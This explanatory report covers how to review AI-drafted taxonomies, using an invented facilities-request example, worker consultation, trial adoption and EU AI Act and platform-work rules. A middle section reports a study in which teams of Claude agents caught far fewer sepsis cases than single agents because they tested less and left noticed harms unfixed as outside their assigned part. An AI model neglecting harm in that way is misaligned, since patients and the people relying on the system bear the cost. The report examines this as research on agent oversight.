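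The comparison also revealed a weakness in the new taxonomy's material. Seven of the ten schemes fully covered risks to how society functions, but only 34 of the 8,356 model-generated scenarios, or 0.4%, concerned them. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to starting from individual tasks, which seems right, since harms such as the collapse of a public institution don't fall within any one job. Another category, for geopolitical and security risks, came only from the real incidents, because the model generated no scenarios that belonged there.

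However, they compared the schemes only against their own 15 categories, so the table shows what the other ten lack but would omit a category that all ten have and theirs does not. Some of the gaps also reflect a difference in purpose. One of the ten schemes covers harms from speech generators, so it has little reason to mention operational failures in a warehouse.

The facilities manager should therefore check the draft against other schemes, and those schemes against the draft. She could use the team's old ticket menu, the cleaning contractor's incident log and another company's list of request types. If the contractor's log has a heading for "access and lighting out of hours" and the draft has no equivalent, the gap is obvious. The comparison cannot reveal a problem that none of the schemes mentions.

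La Malfa and colleagues' test with workers shows how much the choice of scheme can matter for a single event. A family doctor considered a case in which a patient gets the wrong medication. She thought the new taxonomy captured the danger to the patient, while one rival emphasized data and privacy and the other emphasized the technical failure. The case would probably go to a different department under each scheme.

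The workers found the new taxonomy slightly easier to use than the list it extends (5.75 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale). They preferred it in 54 of 130 comparisons and the older list in 30, and rated the two equally in 46. The advantage is modest, and ease of use is not evidence that a scheme treats people fairly.

### Ask the people whose work it sorts

Winograd conceded that a description of people's work succeeds only if they help make it. The cleaners also know things that re-sorting the requests would not reveal. They might explain that they prop the supply-room door open with a bucket, which is why so few of them complain about the lock. Or they might say that the alarm matters far more than the lights, because the contractor blames whoever sets it off.

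The reviewer should show people the draft totals and ask what they think a manager would do with them, because general questions such as "Do you agree with these categories?" will probably get polite answers. She could also ask each person to sort their last five requests into the categories and to name a problem they have never bothered to report.

Consultation tends to miss people who are hard to reach. La Malfa and colleagues recruited their 26 workers from software, data science, design, health care and finance, and all of them used AI daily. That sample was reasonable for a study of computer-based tasks, but it provides little evidence of how a cleaner would judge the taxonomy. In the facilities example, a 2 p.m. meeting would exclude the night shift. The company should meet those workers at the start of their shift, in paid time and without the contractor's supervisor in the room.

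### Adopt it for a trial

Some problems appear only when people use the scheme, so the company should first adopt it on a trial basis. A trial also delays the point at which the categories become hard to change.

- Version numbers. Every total should carry the number of the version that produced it, so that nobody compares totals from different versions by accident.
- A crosswalk. Suppose version 2 adds "building hours", which takes the cleaners' 100 requests and 60 from office staff who complained that the heating goes off at six. The heating category falls from 300 to 240, although nothing in the building has changed. If the next three months bring 252 heating requests, the real change is a rise of 5%, not a fall of 16%. An agent can produce these figures by sorting the same requests under both versions, but only if the company has kept the original texts.
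- An expiry date. After six months, say, nobody may use the totals in a budget unless a named person has renewed the scheme and given a reason.
- A way to contest the category itself. A form that asks only "Is your request in the right category?" can correct assignment errors. A cleaner also needs to be able to say that the right category does not exist, and to get a written answer from someone other than the person who chose the lens.

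Trials often become permanent because nobody wants to reopen the question. The person renewing the scheme may sign without reading it, especially if she built it. The first three months' totals can also become the baseline for a target, which gives the team a reason to oppose any change. The company should keep trial totals out of targets until it has renewed the scheme at least once.

### Can agents check one another?

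The company could try to save time by having several agents review each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program to sort intensive-care patients into "treat" and "discharge". Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Missing a case of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was fatal.

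The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Nobody could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445. A limit of $1,000 allows only 14 treatments, enough for half of the patients with sepsis. The agents had to make a value choice between patients and the budget.

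For three of the five models, a team of one managing agent and eight programming agents caught fewer cases than a single agent. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview, 36 lower for Opus 4.7 and 35 lower for Opus 4.6. For the other two models, the gaps were about one and five points. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. A model's performance alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how its teams will do on another task.

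Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. Review did not reliably help, even when they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task, but not consistently.

The main reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed less harm. When they did notice it, they were less likely to fix it, because it was outside their assigned part. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the gap in the news task less well.

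In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command also helped teams of an older model, Opus 4.1. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to judge what the agents had done, so the remedy may work less well elsewhere.

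The facilities manager could write "every group of staff must have at least 80% coverage" into the instructions and make one agent responsible for that requirement, with the power to reopen a finished scheme. That agent would probably have caught the cleaners' missing category. In agentic clustering, by contrast, the critic only reports problems, and the orchestrator decides what to do about them.

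Srinivasan and colleagues counted a team of agents as successful if it behaved like a single agent. But a single agent that sorts requests by type of fault would also leave out the cleaners. Agents can enforce a written requirement, but the company still has to decide that covering the cleaners matters.

### Objections

In the example, a full review might start with about 13 hours to go through the decisions, the record, the leftover requests, the group figures, the rival schemes and the comparison, and to set up the trial. Three one-hour meetings, each with the reviewer and two workers, would add nine person-hours. The total of 22 hours is about three working days, which seems reasonable for a scheme that will guide a year's maintenance spending. But an organization that drafts a hundred schemes a year would need about 1,600 hours from reviewers, which is close to a full-time job, and another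 600 from the workers they meet, so it has to decide which schemes to review in full.

Consultation can also be a formality. A company may show people the categories after it has printed the forms, and then report that it consulted them. A simple check is to count how many categories changed as a result. If none changed in several reviews, either the drafts were unusually good or the company ignored the comments. Publishing each objection with a reply makes it harder to ignore people, but it gives them no power over the decision.

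The most vocal group may take over the process. Office staff send 70% of the requests and know how to write a persuasive email, so they could easily get five categories for heating while the cleaners get none. It helps to ask each group separately and to ask for examples instead of votes. Anyone who wants a new category should have to name some requests that belong in it and a decision it would change. A group can still exaggerate, but a category that hardly anybody uses during the trial is easy to remove.

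Surveillance is the most serious objection, because the review requires information about who sent what. The cleaners' requests show which floor they were on and when, so a contractor could use them to check how fast they work. The gardeners sent only ten requests, so their manager could probably guess who wrote each one. Hiding small groups, as Clio does, would protect the gardeners' privacy but also hide their problems.

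The company can reduce the risk by recording the team and shift instead of the name, and by having someone outside the line of management calculate the group figures. It can discuss a small group's results with that group and omit those results from wider reports. Once the review is over, it should delete the link between requests and groups. If the cleaners would still rather not appear in the figures, the company has good reason to leave them out and ask them directly what they need.

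### When a light check is enough

Many schemes do not need a full review. If a technician has an agent sort her own notes so that she can find them again, the only person who suffers from a bad category is the one who can change it. A light check seems sufficient when all of the following are true:

- Nobody will use the totals to decide on money, jobs, workloads or rankings.
- The people who use the categories are the people whose work they describe.
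- Someone could discard the scheme tomorrow without breaking a form, a report or another program.

For a light check, a reviewer could read 20 leftover items, look at coverage by group if the groups are already on record, and set an expiry date for the scheme, all in about half an hour. The expiry date matters most, because a scheme someone creates for their own convenience can later appear in somebody's budget.

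The number of items a scheme covers is a poor guide to how much review it needs. A scheme for sorting a million photographs may not affect anyone's job, but one that sorts 40 employees into "core" and "support" should get a full review.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended to make or support certain decisions about workers, including hiring, promotion, dismissal, performance evaluation, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before they use such a system, and assign a competent person to oversee it. The Act doesn't require employers to get workers' agreement, though national laws may add a right to consultation.

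These duties do not apply yet. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) gave the start date as 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had already moved it to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of them, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated that month.

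These duties will apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company therefore has a legal reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if its categories need work. It is unclear whether changing the categories would count as a significant change of design.

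The Act may not cover the drafting of categories. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and do not profile individuals. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. An agent that groups facilities requests by fault is probably not high-risk even without the exemption. If a manager later uses its categories in an ordinary spreadsheet to rank cleaners by number of complaints, the categories affect the ranking, but there may still be no high-risk AI system involved.

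Data protection law already restricts ordinary employers' use of fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The 2026 regulation also allows more organizations to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. They may do so only exceptionally and where strictly necessary, so a company that wants to measure coverage by group should start with shift and site.

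The Platform Work Directive gives more specific protection to people who find work through apps. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes it as the EU's first set of duties on algorithmic transparency. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

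Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, but the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, put the final number at four. A cleaner who gets her shifts through an app in Estonia should now have these rights, while one in France has to wait because the government is still drafting its law. The directive covers the invented company's night cleaners only if they get their work through a platform.

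Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, asks whether workers and regulators will be able to see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them. Categories are even harder to see than decisions. If an app stops offering work to a cleaner because it has no category for the kind of cleaning she does, she may be able to demand a human review of her ranking, but the reviewer could confirm that the app applied its categories correctly and leave her without work.
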